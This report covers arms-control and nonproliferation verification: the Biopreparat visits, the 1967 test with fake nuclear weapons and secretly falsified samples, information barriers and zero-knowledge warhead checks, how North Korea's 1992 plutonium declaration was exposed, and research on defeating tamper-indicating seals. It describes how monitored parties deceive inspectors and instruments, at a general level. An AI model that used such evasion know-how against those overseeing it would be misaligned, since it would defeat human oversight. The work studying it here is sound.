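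Without an insider, the same team's evidence would have been a dented door, some very large fermenters and unconvincing explanations. Those were good reasons for suspicion, but hardly proof of a weapons programme. It is also hard to say how reliable the visitors' judgement would have been, because nobody scored it the way American researchers had scored inspectors' judgement in a 1967 trial with fake nuclear weapons.

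Soviet visits to American sites did not clear the United States of suspicion, which shows how little a tour can settle when the two sides distrust each other. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four sites and saw derelict equipment from a weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviets claimed that the Americans had merely mothballed the programme. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Davis believed that the tour had persuaded some of the Soviet visitors, but that hardliners in Moscow had prevailed.

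Overseers cannot always find an insider when they need one. Biopreparat operated for 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and presumably few of its employees had his chance to travel. Some who stayed were willing to talk, but at a risk. In December 1992, when Urban took a film crew to Pasechnik's old institute, the new director said the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. The Russian government had already admitted the opposite to the United Nations. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

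Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors. That September, Russia agreed to further visits, but only to non-military sites. A minister later told the British Parliament that British and American teams visited four of these sites in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). Even at these sites, the Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the visitors could not fully explore suspicious buildings next door unless they gave up a visit elsewhere. Talks about the military sites made no progress, and the process ended in 1996.

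Alibek told Frontline, in *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, that the defence ministry had stored the weapons at its own facilities. The known insiders could not make up for the lack of access to those sites. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, and that no military officer who ran the programme had spoken about it except to deny it or its purpose. The military institutes were still closed to outsiders when he wrote. Visits and defectors were separate sources, but both provided much better information about Biopreparat than about the military sites.

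## The 1967 American test with fake nuclear weapons

Unlike the visits to Biopreparat, the 1967 American test let researchers count how often inspectors were right, because the organisers had made the fakes and knew which objects were real.

The test grew out of a 1965 American proposal that both superpowers destroy nuclear weapons in front of inspectors and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses, 60,000 kilograms from the United States and 40,000 from the Soviet Union. Officials did not know whether inspectors could tell real weapons from fakes, or how many design secrets they would learn by watching. FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP* describes the joint programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used to test such ideas. From June to October 1967 the programme ran Field Test FT-34 at four working weapons plants. The main source is the once-secret final report,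 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969).

### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

The organisers took 40 weapons due for retirement, added 32 fakes, and divided them into four identical batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes. The 26 inspectors were military officers, one of them retired. They had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training. Two were chief inspectors, and the rest worked in teams of two or four.

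The teams had four levels of access, each adding to the one below. At the lowest level, they could weigh a weapon and examine and measure its outside, with tape covering its markings and access doors. At the second, they could look through the opened doors and use Geiger counters. The third level added photographs, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers, which identify radioactive materials by the energy of their gamma rays. At the highest level, the teams could study X-ray plates.

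Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. They got 478 of 720 calls right, or about 66%.

Five teams of three specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories later did the exercise on paper. They received the information available at each level, plus a fifth set of data that came from taking each weapon completely apart. Nobody had collected this fifth set in the field.

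| Access | Real weapons recognised, field | Fakes recognised, field | Real weapons recognised, paper | Fakes recognised, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 85% | 3% | 98% | 8% |
| Open doors, Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 98% | 23% |
| Photographs, radiation instruments | 92% | 53% | 100% | 23% |
| X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 96% | 58% |
| Full disassembly data | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 100% |

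The inspectors' overall score is less impressive than it looks, because 40 of the 72 weapons were real and calling every weapon real without looking would have scored 56%. At the lowest access level, the teams scored 48%. They missed nearly all the fakes and called 15% of the real weapons fake, so a real weapon was about five times as likely as a fake one to be called fake. The final report attributed many of these calls to guesswork.

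The default rule explains part of the gap between the figures for real weapons and fakes. An inspector with only a vague suspicion had to call the weapon real, which was correct for real weapons but wrong for fakes. Under a looser rule, inspectors would probably have caught more fakes but also raised more false alarms.

The quality of the fakes mattered as much. The builders made four types. They expected inspectors to recognise one type at the second access level, another at the third and another from the X-rays, and designed the last to pass at every level. On that plan, inspectors would have recognised 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the fakes as their access increased. Inspectors did better than this at the second level and worse with X-rays. A real cheat would have no reason to use the three inferior types, so the 62% is probably too optimistic for a treaty inspection.

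More information did not always help the teams recognise fakes. The four-man teams recognised 75% of the fakes before they saw X-rays and 62% afterwards, while the two-man teams improved from 31% to 62%. There were only four teams of each size, so the drop may be due to chance. No team identified all 18 weapons in a batch correctly, with the best getting 17 right and the worst seven.

The specialists scored 67% over the first four levels, almost the same as the officers, but they made different mistakes. They rarely called a real weapon fake, and they accepted more fakes as real. At the third level, for example, they recognised only 23% of the fakes, compared with 53% in the field. They seem to have demanded stronger evidence before calling anything fake.

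The specialists were right every time only when they had the full disassembly data. Even then, some were only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with their full force. The organisers had supplied accurate data. In a real inspection, a monitored party that could tamper with the measurements might fool specialists even when they had the full disassembly data.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted from the start that the test was worth holding. Its staff wrote in an internal memorandum, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), that nobody could be certain a weapon was real "short of firing the devices", which they thought neither acceptable nor sensible. They also pointed out that the government had already decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the other side handed over the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium. If so, the inspectors'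 most important job was to measure that material.

### Seven detections in 187 attempts

The teams tried to match the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of everything that came out of them, but their totals differed by up to 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). That was only about 3% of a batch's weight, but it equalled about 93% of the weight of the uranium and plutonium recovered from one batch, so almost all the nuclear material could have gone missing without being detected by weighing.

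Laboratory analysis is far more precise, but the inspectors had to use the plants' own laboratories. As part of the test, plant staff secretly falsified 187 of the 504 "sample operations", each a single step in analyzing one sample.

| Exercise | Operations falsified | Correctly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, military inspectors | 48 | 3 |
| Uranium, military inspectors | 32 | 0 |
| Extra uranium exercise, military inspectors | 95 | 4 |
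| Extra uranium exercise, professional scientists | 12 | 0 |

All four detections in the extra uranium exercise followed mistakes by the deceivers. Three happened because rigged equipment malfunctioned, and the fourth because a technician said something revealing in front of the inspectors without realising it mattered. After the organisers fixed the equipment and briefed the technicians better, the inspectors caught no more malfunctions or revealing remarks.

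In this exercise the inspectors kept custody of the uranium samples, but the plant controlled the instruments and chemicals. Some teams did the analysis themselves and others watched technicians do it. Doing the analysis gave teams no advantage, since the only two teams that detected anything had just watched.

The organisers then brought in three scientists who worked for the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, each a specialist in one of the techniques. They took longer over each sample than the officers had, partly because they stopped to list ways someone might deceive them. They still detected none of the 12 falsified operations. Twelve attempts are too few to show that expertise is useless, because experts who could catch one falsification in ten would miss all 12 more than a quarter of the time. But experts who could catch one in three would miss all 12 less than 1% of the time.

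Inspectors detected about 4% of the falsifications, which the final report called "a substantial risk for the evader". The risk does accumulate, since a monitored party with a 4% chance of exposure each time would have about an even chance of being caught at least once in 18 attempts. But most of the detections came from malfunctions and slips, which became less frequent as the test went on. The figures better support another of the report's conclusions, that inspectors are easy to deceive in a laboratory that the other side controls.

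The falsified results overstated the uranium by about 2%. Specialists who met after the test thought that a determined host could overstate it by about 5% and that skilled analysts would probably notice anything larger. If the Soviet Union had overstated its 40,000 kilograms by 5%, it could have kept back about 1,900 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

The report therefore recommended that inspectors have complete control of the equipment and materials used to analyse samples. They could bring their own laboratory or send the samples home, but for inspections abroad the report preferred a laboratory on site, to avoid delays. Independent analysis of samples can expose a false account, as it did with North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992. Inspectors can't analyse a whole warhead this way, though, because no state would let them take one away.

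### What better access revealed

Classification specialists attended every inspection and counted the classified items on view. The plants exposed 34 at the lowest level of access, 41 and 60 at the next two levels, and 112 at the highest. The X-ray plates accounted for the entire increase from 60 to 112. The inspectors noticed or recorded only about 56% of what they could have seen, but a foreign team chosen to look for secrets would presumably have done better.

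The organisers also asked a group of anonymous weapons experts to score how much the information would be worth to a foreign country, because a count gives a minor detail the same weight as a major secret. The experts' average scores can be compared with the share of correct calls in the field and paper exercises combined.

| Access | Correct calls | Value of information revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 53% | 8.6 |
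| Open doors, Geiger counter | 67% | 18.1 |
| Photographs, radiation instruments | 71% | 27.4 |
| X-ray plates | 80% | 97.2 |
| Full disassembly data | 100% | 445.2 |

By these scores, X-rays made the calls nine percentage points more accurate and multiplied the value of the revealed information by about three and a half. Full disassembly would have removed the remaining errors but revealed far more. The score for the information revealed by disassembly is the least reliable, because a few experts rated a complete weapon design extremely highly, which raised the average.

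Atomic Energy Commission staff wrote that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive information about some of the thermonuclear weapons. They would not have agreed that the second level offers the best trade-off, although it looks that way in the table. The Commission had an institutional interest in secrecy, but it also knew the weapons' designs.

Some of the leaks were avoidable. The plants had not tried to hide anything during the test, and inspectors worked out design details from things like tools and empty shipping containers. The final report proposed using a special building and general-purpose tools, masking weapon surfaces, and cleaning thoroughly. It estimated that these precautions would cut the number of exposed secrets from 34 to one at the lowest level, where inspectors were mostly guessing, but only from 112 to 59 at the highest.

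### Checking a warhead without learning its design

For the next half-century, much of the research on warhead inspection aimed to avoid this trade-off. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, describe an early step in 1989, when American scientists took their own gamma-ray detector aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. They placed it about 70 centimetres from the centre of a nuclear warhead for around 20 minutes and confirmed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Most analysts think this one reading revealed no sensitive design information, but that a series of readings from different distances might have.

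An information barrier lets the instrument take a revealing measurement but shows the inspectors only "pass" or "fail". The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed one between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. Their device checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons use, and whether the plutonium's mass exceeded an agreed minimum. These checks were suitable for monitoring stores of weapons plutonium, but they could not show that an object was a warhead.

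Inspectors can go further by measuring a warhead that they have good reason to trust, then checking whether other objects match this template. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that does this with only 16 numbers from the gamma-ray spectrum. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the method works only if the template is genuine. If the template is a fake, matching fakes will pass and real warheads will fail. One solution is to take the template from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a state that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own deterrent.

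Even 16 numbers may contain secrets. A zero-knowledge test, an idea from cryptography, aims to prove that two objects match without revealing anything else about them. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* summarises a version for warheads that Glaser and colleagues proposed in 2014.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 3,000 neutrons from a beam pass through one spot on the trusted warhead and reach a detector. To hide this number from the inspectors, the owner secretly loads the detector with 7,000 counts beforehand, so it reads 10,000. The owner chooses the starting count for every other spot to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead gives a reading of about 10,000 everywhere and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. If 3,500 neutrons pass through the same spot on a fake, the detector reads 10,500. The difference of 500 is easy to see because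 random variation in such a count is normally about 100.

The owner could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which of two sets prepared by the owner to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the object under test. If they choose the opposite of what the owner wanted, both readings come out wrong. The owner has a one in two chance of going undetected once, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so ten times in a row.

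Loading detectors in advance has a drawback, because the loaded detectors contain secret information. According to R&D World, CONFIDANTE, a system from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, avoids this problem and lets inspectors watch the measurement as it happens. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, report laboratory tests of an imaging system of this general kind. A patterned mask makes the neutron signals from two identical objects balance, so a count that is too high or too low indicates that the objects differ. They judged that, over twenty trials, the system raised alarms often enough to encourage a state to comply.

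### Who builds the instrument

All these methods replace trust in the warhead's owner with trust in an instrument. The inspectors and the owner need different assurances about that instrument, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls authentication and certification. Authentication gives the inspectors confidence that the instrument works properly and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification gives the owner confidence that it is safe near a warhead and does not store or transmit secrets. The two conflict because an owner who takes the instrument away to certify it has a good opportunity to tamper with it. The paper calls authentication an open problem.

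The Trilateral Initiative ended without solving this problem. Its experts considered having the IAEA build the equipment, but the states might then have needed 18 months to review it. The experts preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would take one to examine and put the rest under seal.

Britain and Norway later worked together on an information barrier. Cliff and colleagues explain that nuclear-armed states tend to insist on making any equipment used on their warheads, which gives other states little reason to trust the results. The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a prototype from simple commercial parts. Each prototype showed either a green or a red light. Inspectors could ask for a part to examine, and after use they could have everything checked except the module that processed the data. The prototypes detected cobalt-60 in a mock weapon, so the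 project tested whether the countries could cooperate rather than whether the device would work on a warhead.

Simple parts matter because nobody can fully inspect a modern computer chip. It may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to show, and one hidden addition could falsify a result or record a secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that instead uses about 500 ordinary electrical components, most of them large enough to check one by one.

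Their instrument sends pulses of neutrons through an object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so their arrival time shows their energy, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one in which it does not. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness also sits in the beam and changes the counts, so the inspectors can compare two objects without learning what either contains. The idea for the sheet comes from an earlier paper, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019).

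In the main test, a foil of highly enriched uranium stood in for the trusted warhead and a plate of depleted uranium stood in for a fake. Their ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, a difference about six times the combined measurement uncertainty. The result was clear, but the case was easy because the objects were flat and simple, and one was almost pure uranium-235 while the other contained very little. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium, or a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. They also left out two of the harder parts of authentication, which are checking the detector, cables and neutron source, and making sure that nobody swaps a component during manufacture or shipping.

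For the second problem, they suggest that the inspecting side supply several copies and the owner take all but two apart. If two of ten copies were doctored, the chance that both would survive is one in 45. A single doctored copy would survive one time in five, but the other surviving copy would be undoctored and might reveal the tampering. The scheme mainly protects the owner. Inspectors would need a similar check after the owner had handled the instruments, and either check works only if the examiner can recognise tampering.

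Zero-knowledge methods can also protect records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that would let a state prove that its warhead records comply with a treaty without disclosing them. Someone would still have to check that the warheads match the records.

Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads to another party under an arms-control agreement. Their work appeared at a bad time for such agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing had replaced it two months later, according to VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

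In a 2021 article summarised in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Podvig proposes verifying disarmament without measuring warheads. A disarming state would put all its weapons in a closed part of its nuclear complex and declare only the total amount of nuclear material inside. It would dismantle the weapons in private, and inspectors would measure the material that came out in unclassified form. This is close to the Atomic Energy Commission staff's view in 1967 that the material mattered more than the weapons. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a warhead was real, but they would need to trust the declared total and control the laboratory that measured what came out.

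## North Korea's plutonium declaration, 1992

In 1992 the IAEA had to check how much plutonium North Korea had made. It could send its samples abroad, unlike the American inspectors of 1967, who worked in laboratories their hosts controlled and missed nearly every falsified sample.

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it sent the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), part of the agency's official history, records that North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated from its own reactor's fuel, in a single production run in 1990.

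The plutonium came from Yongbyon, a nuclear centre about 100 kilometres north of the capital. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes an unfinished "Radiochemical Laboratory" there, 180 metres long and six storeys high. It was a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. North Korea said its staff had processed a few damaged rods from a small reactor nearby, recovering about 90 grams of plutonium and losing another 40 in the waste. Albright calculates that this amount would require only about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods. A bomb can require up to 10 kilograms, including losses during manufacture.

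North Korea controlled the plant, its staff and its operating records. It seemed confident in its story and invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, including ones missing from the report.

### Dating plutonium from dust

Inspectors wiped surfaces in and around the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers turn liquid plutonium into a solid oxide. These "swipes" can pick up particles too small to see. The IAEA had recently begun to use the technique, in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector at the time, recalls that the North Koreans readily agreed to each swipe and "didn't know what we could learn." His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory.

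Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241. Half of it decays in 14.3 years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *United States of Americium*. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. Americium then builds up at a known rate, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows when the plutonium was separated.

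Plutonium-241 loses about 4.7% of its atoms each year. If a laboratory had analysed swipes in the middle of 1992, it would have found these proportions:

| Years since separation | Plutonium-241 left from 1,000 atoms | Americium-241 formed | Date of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 953 | 47 | Mid-1991 |
| 2 | 908 | 92 | Mid-1990 |
| 3 | 865 | 135 | Mid-1989 |

The plutonium's age in years is 14.3 × log₂(1 + A/P), where 14.3 is the half-life of plutonium-241 in years, and A and P are the numbers of americium-241 and plutonium-241 atoms. A swipe with 92 atoms of americium-241 for every 908 of plutonium-241 would be about two years old, which fits North Korea's declaration quite well. A swipe with 135 for every 865 would be about three years old, which does not fit. Albright's explanation uses an older estimate of the half-life, 13.2 years, which would make the two-year-old sample look about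 two months younger. That error is too small to confuse one year with the next.

Fitzgerald and Inn, in *How Old Is It?*, used the method to date a 38-year-old reference sample to within two weeks of its documented separation. Dust from a working plant is harder to date than a laboratory standard, but the IAEA only needed to tell one year from another.

According to Albright, the swipes were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA has said publicly only that there seemed to have been several separation campaigns. Fedchenko's *Nuclear forensic analysis* repeats the three dates but cites Albright for them, so the claim of several campaigns is better supported than the exact years.

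Cleaning solvents and mixed dust could both have distorted the dates. North Korean staff had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other, so the IAEA also tested samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents. It found the same kind of inconsistency there. A single swipe can also pick up dust from different years. Equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would give a date of almost exactly 1990, so mixing could have made a false declaration look true.

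### Waste that did not match the plutonium

Inspectors also sampled the declared plutonium and the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel. Reprocessing always leaves a little plutonium in the waste. Chemical separation doesn't change the mix of plutonium isotopes, so the plutonium in the waste should have had the same mix as the declared plutonium. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes was different.

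In a briefing to the UN Security Council, IAEA director general Hans Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There should be more of both somewhere, since neither matched the other.

The isotopes also suggested that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had said. More irradiation produces more plutonium, so this too pointed to a larger total.

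North Korea replied that its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975, using fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that waste from this experiment had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation across the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies. But North Korea produced few operating records to support them, and they did not explain the glove boxes.

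The table above shows why the 1975 story could not explain every date. Plutonium separated in 1975 would have lost more than half its plutonium-241 by 1992, so mixing a little of it with dust from 1990 could produce a date of 1989. But a mixture can't look younger than its newest ingredient, so adding old plutonium to that dust could not produce a date of 1991.

### A building with a hidden storey

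If North Korea had separated more plutonium than the 90 grams it declared, inspectors were better off looking for the waste than for the metal. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic metres, and 10 kilograms about 2,000.

Another government had told the IAEA about possible waste sites at Yongbyon. On 14 September 1992, two IAEA officials visited one of these sites, a building about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts said the building had one storey, and the officials saw only military equipment inside. They had no instruments for finding a hidden basement.

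American satellites had photographed the same building during construction. Early pictures showed two storeys, but in later ones someone had piled earth around the lower storey, leaving only the upper one visible. The pictures also showed two trenches running from the laboratory to the building, which suggested buried pipes.

Other photographs showed an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, the usual layout for storing waste from a Soviet-supplied research reactor. IAEA inspectors knew a very similar site near Baghdad. Later pictures showed that the North Koreans had covered the one at Yongbyon with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. A declared waste store nearby was new and hardly used. Blix said the North Koreans covered the outdoor site in the autumn of 1992, but an American official told Albright that both sites were camouflaged shortly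 before inspections began that spring.

The camouflage was good enough to fool a visitor, and might have fooled analysts with no earlier satellite pictures. It failed because the Americans had kept the older pictures. Comparing photographs showed that the building's ground floor had been buried, which an ordinary warehouse rarely needs, and this change was the best evidence of concealment. India's engineers at Pokhran later tried to make each day's photograph look like the last.

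### The demand for a special inspection

North Korea objected that the photographs came from a hostile country. The objection had some merit, because the IAEA could not check how the United States had chosen them. American laboratories had also analysed some of the samples, so the photographs and the sample analyses were not completely independent. But the IAEA's own laboratory in Austria and others in Europe had worked on the samples too. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, before the agency had seen the photographs of the hidden storey. North Korea would also have needed separate explanations for the dust, the isotopes in the waste and the landscaping.

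After months of fruitless talks, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The safeguards agreement allowed this when a state's information was not adequate for the IAEA to do its job, but the agency had never used the power at an undeclared site. Blix wanted access to both sites to take samples, and records that would clear up the discrepancies. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work.

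The IAEA's governing board, made up of member states, met later that month. In a closed session, officials went through the sample results and showed the satellite pictures in sequence, from the exposed waste site to the finished landscaping. Perricos recalls that the board had never seen such a presentation about a particular state. On 25 February, the board called on North Korea to grant access, without a vote.

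On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required three months' notice of withdrawal. It called the American intelligence fabricated and warned that the United States would demand "one military site today and another tomorrow". It also complained about a large American and South Korean military exercise that had just resumed.

North Korea's worry about military secrets was understandable, because a state with a powerful enemy has good reason to fear inspections based on that enemy's intelligence. But Blix offered to discuss ways to protect those secrets, and said he was interested only in the spaces under the building's floor. If a state could keep inspectors out of a site by calling it military, it could station soldiers at any site it wanted to hide.

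On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May the council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect, and still refused the special inspection.

### Grams or kilograms

The IAEA's inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because a particle's age is the same whether the campaign produced 10 grams or 10 kilograms. They considered that North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from the research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or taken many more rods from the larger reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

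Albright estimated the most plutonium the second possibility could have produced. The larger reactor shut down in 1989 for about 70 days, long enough to replace at least half its fuel. He calculated that 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel would have contained about 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. If the plant recovered 90% of that, North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The top of that range is more than 140 times what North Korea declared. Albright warned that such estimates might be high, because nobody wanted to underestimate the danger.

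The fuel in the reactor could settle the question. North Korea said that nearly all of it had been there since the reactor started in 1986. Fuel loaded in 1989 would have had less time to absorb neutrons, so the IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions when North Korea next emptied the reactor. The IAEA needed to know the positions because fuel near the centre receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge, so a newer rod from the centre could look like an older one from the edge.

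In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without these measures. The work went much faster than expected, apparently because North Korea used a machine unknown to Western intelligence. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample rods later from the storage pond, but by then nobody could have determined where in the reactor each rod had been. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the result "irreversible". North Korea had not convinced the IAEA that its declaration was true, but it could still deny the agency the evidence needed to correct the declaration.

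Detecting the false declaration also made monitoring harder for a while, because North Korea restricted inspections after the dispute began. When inspectors returned to the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, they were surprised to find a second production line nearly complete. Some seals were broken, and cameras had stopped for long periods. The inspectors took new samples, and the early results showed no sign that the plant had processed recently irradiated fuel.

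In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and an American-led consortium would supply two modern reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste sites. Fischer thinks Washington could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept letting it separate more.

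Critics complained that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started, and they were right that exposure had not made it comply. Still, if the IAEA had accepted the declared 90 grams, it would have had much less reason to object as the plant expanded. The evidence gave other governments grounds to act, but they then had to decide what they were willing to pay or risk.

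*Implementation of the agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (Blix, 1996) reported no progress even on preserving the information needed to check the original declaration. In 2008, during later disarmament talks, North Korea gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records. Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency — then takes it away* (2008) says the records covered reprocessing in 1990, 2003 and 2005, so sixteen years after the swipes, North Korea was apparently still admitting to only one early campaign at the plant.

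Albright told the journalist Greg Webb that North Korea's figures that year implied it had produced a total of about 38 kilograms of plutonium. If Albright's upper estimate for 1989 was right, the true total would have been between a sixth and a third higher. He added that the graphite in the reactor's core, which North Korea had never replaced, should still hold a record of how much plutonium the reactor had produced. North Korea would have to let someone in to sample it. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal official who helped negotiate the 1992 agreement, told NK News that North Korea was unlikely to invite inspectors back voluntarily, because they had caught it under-reporting the first time.

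## Seals, emissions tests and Stuxnet: deceiving instruments the overseer trusts

The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration by taking samples to laboratories that North Korea did not control. Most monitoring equipment, however, has to stay in place. A seal may spend months on a container among people who want to open it, and a carmaker knows in advance how the official exhaust test will run. The overseer can get a false result from the seal or the test despite having chosen both. Similarly, the control screens at an Iranian uranium plant showed its operators normal readings while the Stuxnet malware was damaging the centrifuges.

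### Seals that take less than a minute to defeat

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent about 15 years attacking tamper-indicating seals. The team defined defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. Cutting a seal off does not count, because the inspector would notice.

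The team defeated every seal it studied. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported on 94 seals. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) raised the total to 244, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, with prices that varied by a factor of 10,000. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person using only low-tech methods.

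| Measure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds to the defeat time, and price explained only about 1% of the variation in defeat times (a correlation of 0.10). After an earlier stage of the work, Los Alamos National Laboratory said this had surprised the researchers, who had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat.

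The times leave out practice, which often took much longer than thinking of the attack. The evidence that inspectors would miss the tampering is also uneven. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals. It tested 7% of them in blind trials with people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in less formal trials. After a demonstration or briefing, users accepted that a further 52% would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. So only about 55 of the attacks were shown to work by having users examine the seals and miss the tampering. That is still a large number, though a team whose job is to break seals may overestimate its success on the rest.

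In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) wrote that at least 20 of the kinds of seal they had defeated were then in nuclear use somewhere in the world, but they did not name them. They also argued that monitoring a treaty is much harder than guarding one's own warehouse, because the monitored state owns the building and the material, it can put a whole country's expertise into cheating, and the inspectors are usually absent.

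Sometimes inspectors are allowed only to watch while the facility's staff apply or remove the seals. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* explains that the IAEA lets operators apply a seal or remove it, but not both. Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel will make this rule hard to follow, because casks will arrive almost daily for decades and the agency does not have enough inspectors to be present for each one.

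### Storing proof that nobody has opened the container

Johnston estimated that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and that another 27% had feasible ones that were harder or more costly. The simple countermeasures more often involved changing how people installed and inspected a seal than changing the seal itself. He also wanted inspectors to learn what to look for by practising on seals that someone had already attacked.

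Johnston's more basic objection was that an ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or replace the seal with a counterfeit. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals instead. The inspector stores secret information in the seal at the start, and the seal erases it as soon as it detects an opening. The intruder then has no evidence to hide, and cannot restore the secret without knowing it.

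One prototype seal, the Time Trap, used less than $8 worth of parts. When anyone opens the container, the seal displays the time and a code that is different for every minute, and erases the codes for all later times. An inspector who opens an untouched container at 1.22 p.m. sees the right code for 1.22. If an intruder opened it earlier, the seal has already erased that code. Headquarters can also withhold the codes from the inspector, so that reporting the right one proves she checked the seal.

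Johnston and colleagues applied the same idea to alarms. An intruder can block an alarm signal, so their device would regularly send a secret "all OK" message and stop when it detected an intrusion. But a power cut or a faulty radio would also stop the message, so an overseer would have to accept more false alarms.

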